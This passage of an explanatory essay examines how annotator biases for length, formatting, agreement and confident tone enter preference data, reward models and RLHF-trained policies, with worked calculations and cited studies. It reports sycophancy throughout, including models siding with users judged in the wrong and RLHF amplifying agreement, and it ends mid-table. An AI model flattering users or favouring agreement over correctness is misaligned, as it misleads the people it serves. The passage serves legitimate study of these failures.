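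A nonzero bias weight does no harm while the bias feature keeps its relation to quality. Moya and colleagues divide the loss of performance in a new setting into estimation error, which disappears as the sample grows, and a part caused by the change in setting, which remains. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) state that both sources of the bias weight depend only on the distribution of the training pairs, so more pairs from that distribution do not remove them.

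The problem is worse if the labels themselves follow the bias feature. A reader commenting on the informal account imagined annotators who label by a quick impression that correlates with real quality at 0.8. The impression is then the best possible predictor of the labels, so a model trained on them puts nearly all its weight on it. More labels would only reinforce that weighting, as with the annotators swayed by promotion.

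### If annotators have different aims

The examples so far assumed that all annotators want the same thing. In practice their aims vary, and an aim, like medical expertise in the earlier example, can affect both the prompt and the choice. One person may write requests for help and pick the more helpful answer, while another writes prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour and picks the safer answer. A developer may want to know what the first person would choose on the second person's prompts, but the first person never labelled them.

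Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset with one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They used an extended version with synthetic labels, so that every pair has a choice under each aim. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs and varied how often the annotator's aim matched the type of prompt, from 50% (random) to 100% (as in the original data). They also gave the reward model the aim behind each choice, which ordinary preference labels omit.

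As the match rose from 50% to 100%, the simplest model's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.1% on matching pairs and fell from 60.0% to 54.9% on mismatched pairs. A second model had a separate output for each aim, and a third was a further version trained to remove clues about the type of prompt from its internal representation. At a 90% match, the third model reached 58.9% on mismatched pairs, compared with 55.9% for the simplest. At 100%, all three scored below 55% on mismatched pairs. A larger dataset would contain more mismatched pairs at 90% but still none at 100%.

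Assigning prompts at random removes this confounding, but the annotators' aims can still differ. In the example of the two assistants, half the annotators might choose by quality alone, with weights (2, 0), and half by promotion alone, with weights (0, 2). When a good plain answer is compared with a poor promotional one, the first group picks the good answer 88% of the time and the second group 12%, so the good answer wins 50% of the time overall. A good promotional answer beats a poor plain one 88% of the time in both groups. A uniform population with weights (1, 1) would produce exactly the same two results.

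A third comparison can reveal the mixture. A good promotional answer would beat a good plain one 69% of the time in the divided population and 73% in the uniform one. With enough labels, a developer could detect this 4-point gap and conclude that no single set of weights describes everyone. But the developer could not tell which annotators chose for which reason from pooled labels without annotator IDs.

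Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), who produced the extended HH-RLHF labels, call such unrecorded differences "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the paper showed that averaging over hidden context amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which can give counterintuitive results. The Borda count ranks each option by how often it beats the alternatives, so a third option can change the order of the other two.

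Suppose annotators compare three answers to the budgeting question: good advice with a product recommendation, good plain advice and muddled plain advice. Of these annotators, 60% rank the answers in that order. The other 40% distrust advertising so much that they put the good plain answer first, the muddled one second and the promotional one last. In direct comparisons, the promotional answer beats the good plain one 60% of the time. It also beats the muddled answer 60% of the time, but the good plain answer always beats the muddled one. If all three pairs are equally common, the average win rate is 60% for the promotional answer and 70% for the good plain one.

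A Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each answer ranks them the same way. It predicts that the good plain answer beats the promotional one about 58% of the time, although annotators choose the plain answer only 40% of the time. More labels in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but leave it at about 58%. If the muddled answer were removed from the comparisons, the model would rank the promotional answer first, even though no annotator had changed their mind.

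## What besides quality moves annotators' choices?

The calculations so far assumed how annotators respond to length or promotion. To find out how they actually respond, some researchers search existing ratings for features that accompany high scores. This can show that people rate long answers higher, but not that length is the reason. Others run experiments in which they choose which answers have the feature, so any systematic difference in ratings comes from something they changed.

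### Length and formatting

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people say they want from an AI with the answers they score highly. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants, crowdworkers in 35 countries, first rated from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that answers be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. Each then held about six conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers and 1,396 participants.

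Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were meant to approximate attributes in the survey. For example, the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words stood in for factual content. The other five, which included length, lists and refusals, were not in the survey. The researchers then estimated how the score changed with each feature while the other eleven stayed fixed. They compared only answers to the same prompt from the same participant, and adjusted for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

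| Feature | In the survey? | Change in score per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. The association was modest. An answer one standard deviation longer than another scored about 5 points higher, while the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. Together, the twelve features explained 6.1% of the variation in scores within conversations, on top of the 19.5% that the model's identity and the screen position explained.

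In later turns, participants scored two answers from the same model, which removes differences between models. Chen and colleagues used the weights from the first turn to predict which answer a participant would prefer. The predictions were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer answers again scored higher, but by 1.84 points per standard deviation instead of 5.56. The weights therefore carry over to new choices, but they predict any single choice poorly, probably in part because two answers from one model are often alike.

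These results do not show that length caused the higher scores. Nobody assigned the lengths at random, and Chen and colleagues had no independent measure of whether an answer was correct. A count of capitalised words measures factual content very noisily, so some of length's weight may come from its correlation with quality, as in the earlier calculation.

Some of the extra length probably was useful. The median answer had only 57 words, and a length limit cut off 12.9% of answers in mid-sentence. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written feedback for explicit requests and found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer and 7% for a shorter one. The search missed most indirect requests, so the true shares may be higher. Participants who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the requests came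 from earlier conversations. The weight on length therefore seems to reflect, at least partly, a preference that people can state. That weight was also higher for longer prompts, which may need longer answers.

Length may also create an impression of quality. After each conversation, participants rated their top-scoring answer on the attributes in the survey. They rated it as more factual and informative when it was longer than the other answers, but the number of figures and capitalised words made almost no difference. The longer answers may have contained more facts or only appeared to.

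This ambiguity limits what people's stated priorities can reveal. On average, participants who gave an attribute high priority did not give significantly more weight to the text feature meant to measure it. But they did give higher scores to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute. When Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the relationship disappeared. People seem to reward the attributes they say they value, as they perceive them. But if a long answer looks more factual, people who sincerely prefer factual answers will also reward length. The reasons participants gave for their choices had the same limitation, because those reasons followed perceived attributes far more closely than measured length.

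Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation across people was 0.17, both in units of each person's own spread of scores. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers when the other features were equal. A second estimate of this variation was too imprecise to confirm it.

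The evidence on formatting is thinner. Answers with more lists and headings scored higher, and participants found them more helpful and more creative. This may reflect a real benefit, since lists can make a set of steps easier to follow. Chen and colleagues had only existing answers, so they could not show people the same text with and without headings to test whether formatting alone raises the score. Those answers were short and came from 2023 models, so the findings may not extend to answers of several hundred words, where extra length could take longer to read without adding information.

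### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with users, or flattery of them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a logistic model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those features. With the other features fixed, a single feature changed the probability of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised an answer's probability of being chosen.

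This analysis shows an association, and it depends on GPT-4 to identify what is true. Sharma and colleagues also had separate features for agreement with beliefs the user states and beliefs the user implies. Because these features are correlated, they considered the individual weights unreliable and reported only the combined effect.

They also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained the error, and one that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that a language model had rated as more plausible. Because the workers had no internet access and were judging answers to someone else's mistake, their wrong choices show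 that a persuasive falsehood can fool an annotator, but not that annotators like being agreed with.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to distinguish warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. The grader scored how far each answer supported the user's claim and judged whether the claim was valid. The researchers applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

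| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it occurs where the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement. They add that a dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favor agreement in general. Agreement and correctness usually occur together in such a dataset, which is again the problem of missing overlap.

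The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is harder to explain as a preference for correct answers. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, whereas the HH-RLHF workers judged as if they had written the requests. People may be more drawn to agreement when the opinion is their own. The datasets differ in too many other ways to establish this, and the comparison does not adjust for length or detail.

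*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of approval in three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Participants did not know that the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read one answer, which either approved of the poster's conduct or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chat model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

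Participants rated the quality of approving answers 9% to 15% higher, a difference of 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. Approval also made them less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the two experiments with imagined disputes and by 10% in the live chats. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving answer, compared with 50% after an approving one.

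Cheng and colleagues assigned the answers at random, so these differences are due to the answers. For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict also provides a standard independent of the ratings. By that standard, participants rated the worse answers higher, so an answer's approval of the user is a bias feature in these cases. The verdict reflects one online community's norms, but Cheng and colleagues report that their results on how often models approve of users also hold when crowdworkers' judgements are the standard.

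The live chats have no such standard. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the disapproving model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever the user had done, so some participants who rated that model lower may have been right.

The experiments also had no neutral answer for comparison, because participants often read neutral answers as approval. So it is unclear whether approval attracted people or criticism put them off. Each participant rated only one answer, so the results do not show how often people would choose the approving answer from a pair. Someone who saw both might notice what the approving answer tended to leave out, such as the other person's point of view.

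One of the experiments varied friendliness separately from the verdict by rewriting the answers in the style of a close friend. The friendly style had no significant effect on quality ratings. Users can reasonably want a warm tone, but the higher ratings in this experiment came from approval, not warmth. In another experiment, participants rated the same answers 0.64 points higher when they believed a person had written them, so even a feature outside the text can change a rating.

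Annotators may find unwarranted approval hard to spot. According to Stanford University (2026), the models rarely said outright that a user was right and usually expressed approval in neutral, academic language. Participants called the approving and disapproving models objective about equally often. Telling annotators to penalise flattery would help only if they could recognise it.

### Confident tone

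Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority. Annotators could not see these instructions. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. Because an instruction about tone can also change the content, the researchers checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves.

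The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so they were not a fully independent standard, but the opposite results suggest that tone changed how people judged accuracy.

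The evidence that tone changes preference is weaker. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertive answers were better or better answers sounded more assertive. Answers written under an instruction to be cautious received the lowest quality ratings, but the instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the shorter answers may have been less useful.

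In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality ratings with the errors that other annotators had marked. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Factual errors take more effort to notice than refusals, so an annotator in a hurry can reward a confident but wrong answer because they missed the mistake.

A later paper, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), tested whether hedging helps people reject an AI's errors. Adding hedges only to the AI's wrong statements reduced people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34% and did not significantly change acceptance of correct statements. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, which also flagged some correct statements, none of the changes in acceptance was significant. The test was small, with 36 wrong statements, and it measured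 acceptance instead of preference, but it suggests that people treat tone as a clue to accuracy. Relying on tone is sensible when a model sounds confident only where it is likely to be right, but it misleads annotators when a model sounds equally sure of everything.

### AI annotators

Replacing human annotators with an AI model does not remove the confound. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that automatic evaluators favour longer answers and that human and AI judges share several biases.

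A model's verdicts can favour the user even though it has no personal dispute to be reassured about. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The study tested the models' own verdicts, not their choices between two answers, but a model that judges the conduct acceptable will probably also favour an answer that approves of it.

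An AI annotator's choices also depend on its rubric, the written criteria it applies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to turn values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into rubrics. They selected 20 values that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, then trained a small language model on judgements made with the rubrics. The trained model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the rubrics emphasised the values than when they played them down. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. A well-meant rubric can therefore reward sycophancy, but the experiment does not show that rubrics usually do.

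When one model labels every pair using one rubric, it is likely to apply much the same bias throughout, whereas the biases of a varied group of people partly cancel out. But a developer who finds a fault in the rubric can fix it and have the model relabel the same pairs, which would be slow and expensive with people.

AI annotators can also agree closely with people when the question is narrow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader first assessed the user's claim, then judged whether the answer agreed with it inappropriately. It matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The grader was looking for a defined fault, whereas an annotator choosing the better of two answers has to weigh every fault and merit.

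## Does the reward model copy the bias, or enlarge it?

A reward model copies a bias if it gives a feature the same weight as annotators do, and enlarges the bias if it gives the feature more weight. In the example of the two assistants, the model copied the swayed annotators' preference for promotion, but it rewarded promotion just as much when the annotators were indifferent to it. Researchers test this in practice by measuring how much a reward model's score depends on a feature and comparing that with how people respond to the same feature.

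### Changing one feature at a time

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing the average scores of answers with and without a feature does not isolate that feature's effect on the reward. If negative film reviews also contain more typos, the averages mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. A model that penalized typos but ignored sentiment could then appear to reward positive sentiment.

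A better test uses controlled pairs, which differ in the feature and in little else. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built 200 such pairs for each of several formats by removing formatting, such as bold text or emojis, from answers that contained it. Formatting is fairly easy to remove without changing the words. Changing length or tone requires a rewrite, usually by a language model, and the rewrite often changes other things too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whichever property they told it to change.

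Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for promotion and 0.5 for clean spelling, and the original answers contain typos. Rewriting a plain answer to add promotion also fixes the typos, so the score rises by 1.5 and promotion appears to be worth that much. Rewriting a promotional answer to make it plain removes 1 point and adds 0.5, so promotion appears to be worth only 0.5. Reber and colleagues solve this by having a language model add the promotion and then remove it, and comparing the two rewritten versions. Both have clean spelling, so their scores differ by 1 point, which is the true effect of promotion.

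They prove that this works under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of everything else. The first assumption can easily fail for length. Making an answer longer may add facts, and shortening it again may remove them, so the test counts the value of those facts as an effect of length. Asking people to judge the same pairs partly guards against this error, because they should also prefer the longer version if the added facts are useful. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for finding biases automatically, keeps a candidate bias only if the reward model's choice contradicts the human one and edits in both directions support the explanation.

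### When a large effect may still be a copy

One reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested, FsfairX, was trained on a public collection of 700,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often each format appeared in its chosen and rejected answers, and how often FsfairX scored the version with that format higher in controlled pairs.

| Format | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Version with the format scores higher |
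|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model leans the same way as the labels for all six formats. Its preference for bold text looks much stronger than the labels' preference, but this could happen even if the model copied the labels exactly. Assuming bold text never appeared in both answers of a pair, the answer that had it won about 58% of the time. A reward model that copied this preference would give bold text 0.32 points, since σ(0.32) ≈ 0.58. In a controlled pair, nothing else affects which answer scores higher, so even this small bonus would make the bold version win every time.

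A count of wins therefore shows the direction of a bias better than its size. To show that the reward model enlarges a bias, a test has to compare the size of the score gap with how often people choose the feature, or show that the model's scores and people's choices favor opposite directions.

### Five features judged by models and people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements of controlled pairs to study length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (which they defined as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were about research on language processing. GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer twice using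 the method of Reber and colleagues.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of labels, Skywork.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. They scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, whereas people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. They scored the answer with more jargon higher slightly less than half the time (47.5%), but people preferred it only 20.9% of the time. The models favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers somewhat less often than people did. Three commercial chat models acting as judges did worse on sycophancy,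 picking the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Averaged over the features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with those of the people who judged the same pairs. The models tended to prefer responses with more of a feature, while people slightly preferred those with less. This difference in sign matters more than the difference in size, though Bharadwaj and colleagues compare only the sizes when they describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences.

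Some of the disagreement is noise in the human votes. On the length pairs, the judges' agreement was 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Random votes would average 75%. But random votes would also move the share who preferred the longer answer towards 50%, so noise does not explain why it was only 33.7%. The vagueness test partly measures whether a model recognises the better answer, because the two versions differ in content by design, with the specific one going deeper into one point.

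To look for the source of these leanings, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer had a list structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Yet in the controlled pairs, the majority vote favoured jargon only 20.9% of the time. The reward models' preference for jargon is close to that in the training labels but far from what people think of jargon by itself. One explanation they offer is that features in the training data often occur together, while the edited pairs isolate one feature and make it more noticeable. Answers with jargon may have won for other merits, and the reward models then learned to score jargon itself higher.

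A simple imbalance in the training labels does not explain the models' stronger leaning toward length and vagueness, because these features had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new judgements. The leaning could come from leakage, in which a feature receives weight because it correlates with quality, or from the language model underlying each reward model.

### A correction that can go too far

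Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by adding new training pairs. They selected pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. They created 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, sometimes added ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, and trained the reward models further on them. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

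| Feature | Change in how often the model favours it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

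Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement may have risen. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the models had favoured these features no more often than people did to begin with.

The added pairs, like the earlier comparison that separated quality from promotion, set a good plain answer against a poor promotional one. But the researchers assumed which answer would win instead of asking annotators to choose. In the earlier example, indifferent annotators picked the good plain answer 88% of the time, which gave promotion a weight of zero. If the assumed labels raised that rate to 95%, a − b would be 2.94 and promotion would get a weight of −0.47, so the model would learn to penalise a feature that the annotators had ignored.

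Some newer reward models show the same overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either short (171 words on average) or long (477 words). An older model did better when the correct answer was long, but several newer models, trained on data their developers had curated to remove the preference for length, did worse and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

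Fein and colleagues found that other biases persisted. Opening a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The sycophancy test used questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time.

### How few biased labels it takes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether labels can create a bias, in separate experiments on bold text and lists. For each format, they took preference pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted those that contained the format. They then added a small number of pairs in which an answer with the format beat the same answer without it, and trained a reward model on the mixture. The table shows how often the resulting models scored the formatted version higher in controlled pairs.

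| Biased pairs added | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most about 71,600 pairs before the additions, so 0.70% is roughly 500 pairs. These pairs have such a large effect because the two answers in each differ only in format, so quality cannot explain which one was preferred. The rest of the dataset also has no examples in which the format loses.

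The format won every added comparison, so a model that favours it 77.5% of the time is less biased than those labels. The experiment therefore does not show that training enlarges a mild bias. In ordinary data, the preferences are weaker, quality usually differs too, and some formatted answers lose. The experiment does show that a developer cannot dismiss a bias just because it affects less than 1% of the labels.

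### What held-out accuracy misses

These faults may barely lower held-out accuracy, because the held-out pairs usually have the same correlations as the training pairs. If quality and length have a correlation of 0.6, a program that always picked the longer answer would be right 70% of the time. A model that read the answers imperfectly could get the same score. Testing both on only the 30% of pairs where the shorter answer is better would reveal the difference, because the program would get every one wrong.

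Public benchmarks can be just as insensitive. Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction considerably changed how their models treated jargon and vagueness, but average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed almost the same. When Fein and colleagues reduced the models' dependence on length, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, the successor to that test, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

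Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which shortcuts a reward model learns from a particular dataset. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of PRISM and another 25 on subsets of Community Alignment. Each pair appeared in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets. For each pair, they calculated the average probability that models trained on it gave to the annotator's choice, then subtracted the average for models not trained on it. A large difference means that the models had to memorise the pair because what they learned from other pairs did not predict the annotator's choice.

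In PRISM, where 21 chat models wrote the answers, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model had written an answer. The reward models never saw the writers' names, so they had to recognise them by style. They ranked the 21 writers much as users did, but more consistently. When an answer from a low-ranked writer won, they predicted the result poorly unless that pair of answers had been in their training data. The problem of the two assistants thus appears in real data, where the style of a usually stronger assistant predicts most winners but misleads the reward model when the weaker assistant gives the better answer.

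All the answers in Community Alignment came from one chat model, so the reward models could not use this shortcut. They were unusually poor at predicting unseen choices by people who had at most finished secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the other participants in their English or the topics they discussed. The clearest difference was that nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which suggests that the models had memorised how the researchers collected the data.

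The reward models showed a similar pattern with length. They predicted unseen choices well when the longer or more complex answer had won, but tended to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, some of the most heavily memorised pairs had a chosen answer only one word long. This complicates the earlier calculation about sample size, because a large neural network can memorise each pair that breaks the correlation and still reward length everywhere else.

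Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three rounds, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one, and the extra training probably increased memorisation. Their reward models had only 1 billion parameters, but a reduced test with 3 billion gave similar results. The analysis finds associations between features and memorisation, but does not prove that any feature caused it. It still supports their recommendation to hold out all the answers from some chat models, or all the choices of some groups of users. A random split puts the same chat models and recruitment waves in both the training and test data, so shortcuts learned in training still work on the test data and inflate the accuracy.

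### Leanings from the pretrained model

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so some of its biases may come from pretraining rather than from the preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible reply to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. A Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained with the same preference data, scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

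Llama-based reward models systematically ranked words about individual success and ability higher, while Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words before any reward-model training.

They then trained their own reward models from the two starting points, with identical labels and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but with about 77,000 pairs from Skywork it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In other runs, largely overcoming the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another group's models kept a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve abilities of the original language model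 and may have preserved its leanings too.

One would expect this result if the labels leave some weights undetermined, because the outcome then depends on the starting weights, as it did with the two assistants. A real reward model gets its starting weights from pretraining. Labels that rarely bear on the choice between freedom and love leave those weights largely unchanged.

Inheritance may also help explain political bias in reward models. According to Christian and colleagues, *On the relationship between truth and political bias in language models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) observed this bias but left its source open. The experiments with Llama and Gemma make pretraining a plausible source, although they did not test political opinions.

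Both the preference labels and pretraining affect a reward model's biases. Zhang and colleagues kept the starting model fixed and changed only the labels, which raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Christian and colleagues trained different starting models on the same labels and got different scores. However, the evidence for pretraining comes mainly from one-word answers about values, rather than from tests of length or flattery bias.

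Three of the reward models in Fein and colleagues' sycophancy test shared a training procedure, so they can be roughly compared. Of the two models with 8 billion parameters, the Qwen-based one favoured the user's wrong answer 24% of the time and the Llama-based one 31% of the time. A Qwen-based model with 0.6 billion parameters did so 43% of the time. In this small comparison, the size of the starting model made more difference than its family.

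## What happens to the bias when a model is trained on the reward?

A reward model's biases reach users only when a developer trains a policy on its scores or uses them to choose between answers. Either step can turn a slight bias in the scores into a strong one in the answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier research in which RLHF dramatically amplified a slight length skew in the preference data. This can happen even if the reward model copies the annotators' bias exactly, because training amplifies small differences in score.

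### What a one-point bonus does

Written as a formula, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that all answers to the budgeting question are equally good, that the reference policy recommends a product in 10% of them, and that the reward model gives a recommendation one extra point. Training multiplies the weight of the promotional answers by exp(1/β) and leaves the weight of the plain ones unchanged. The promotional share becomes

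p = 0.1·exp(1/β) / (0.1·exp(1/β) + 0.9)

| β | Promotional share after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.1 | above 99.9% |

A one-point bonus means annotators choose a promotional answer over an equally good plain one 73% of the time, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. Training multiplies the reference policy's odds of promoting by the same 2.7 at β = 1, but by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at β = 0.1. With the lower β, the trained model almost never gives a plain answer, even though annotators preferred one in 27% of these comparisons.

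The KL penalty offers little protection in this case. The reference policy already promotes in one answer out of ten, so a policy that always promotes but otherwise writes the same way has a KL divergence from it of only log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.23 points, while the average reward rises by 0.9. The penalty works much better against strange text that the reference policy would hardly ever write.

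Best-of-N has a similar effect without any training. With 16 samples, the selected answer is promotional unless all 16 are plain, so the promotional share is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. It would be 34% with 4 samples and 99.9% with 64. Because only the order of the scores matters, a bonus of 0.01 points would also produce 81%, whereas training at β = 0.5 with that bonus would raise the share only from 10% to 10.2%. When answers differ in quality, however, a bonus this small affects the choice only between answers with nearly equal scores.

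### Which features spread

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so a more general rule is useful. Let k = 1/β, so that a larger k means stronger training, and let g be any measurable feature of an answer, such as its length. Write E₀ for an average over the reference policy's answers and E_k for an average over the answers of the best policy at strength k. The formula for that policy gives

E_k[g] = E₀[g·exp(k·r)] / E₀[exp(k·r)]

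Differentiating this fraction with respect to k gives

dE_k[g]/dk = E_k[g·r] − E_k[g]·E_k[r]

The right-hand side is the covariance of the feature and the reward under the current policy. It is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to score above average. So as 1/β grows, the average of any feature changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this rule and uses it to explain why models often agree with users more after preference training.

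In the example of equally good answers, the covariance is p(1 − p), where p is the current share of answers that contain promotion. Promotion therefore spreads slowly at first, fastest when half of the answers contain it, and slowly again when most of them do. If the reference policy never produced promotion, the covariance would be zero and the bonus would have no effect.

The rule also covers features that the reward model ignores. With a reward of a·q + b·s, where q is again quality and s is promotion, the covariance of promotion with the reward is

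b·Var(s) + a·Cov(s, q)

The first term is the direct effect of rewarding promotion. The second remains when b = 0, as long as better answers promote more often. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are good, and 18% of the good answers and 2% of the poor ones recommend a product, so the overall share is again 10%. The table compares a reward that depends only on quality with one that weights quality and promotion equally.

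| β | Promotional share, weights (2, 0) | Promotional share, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
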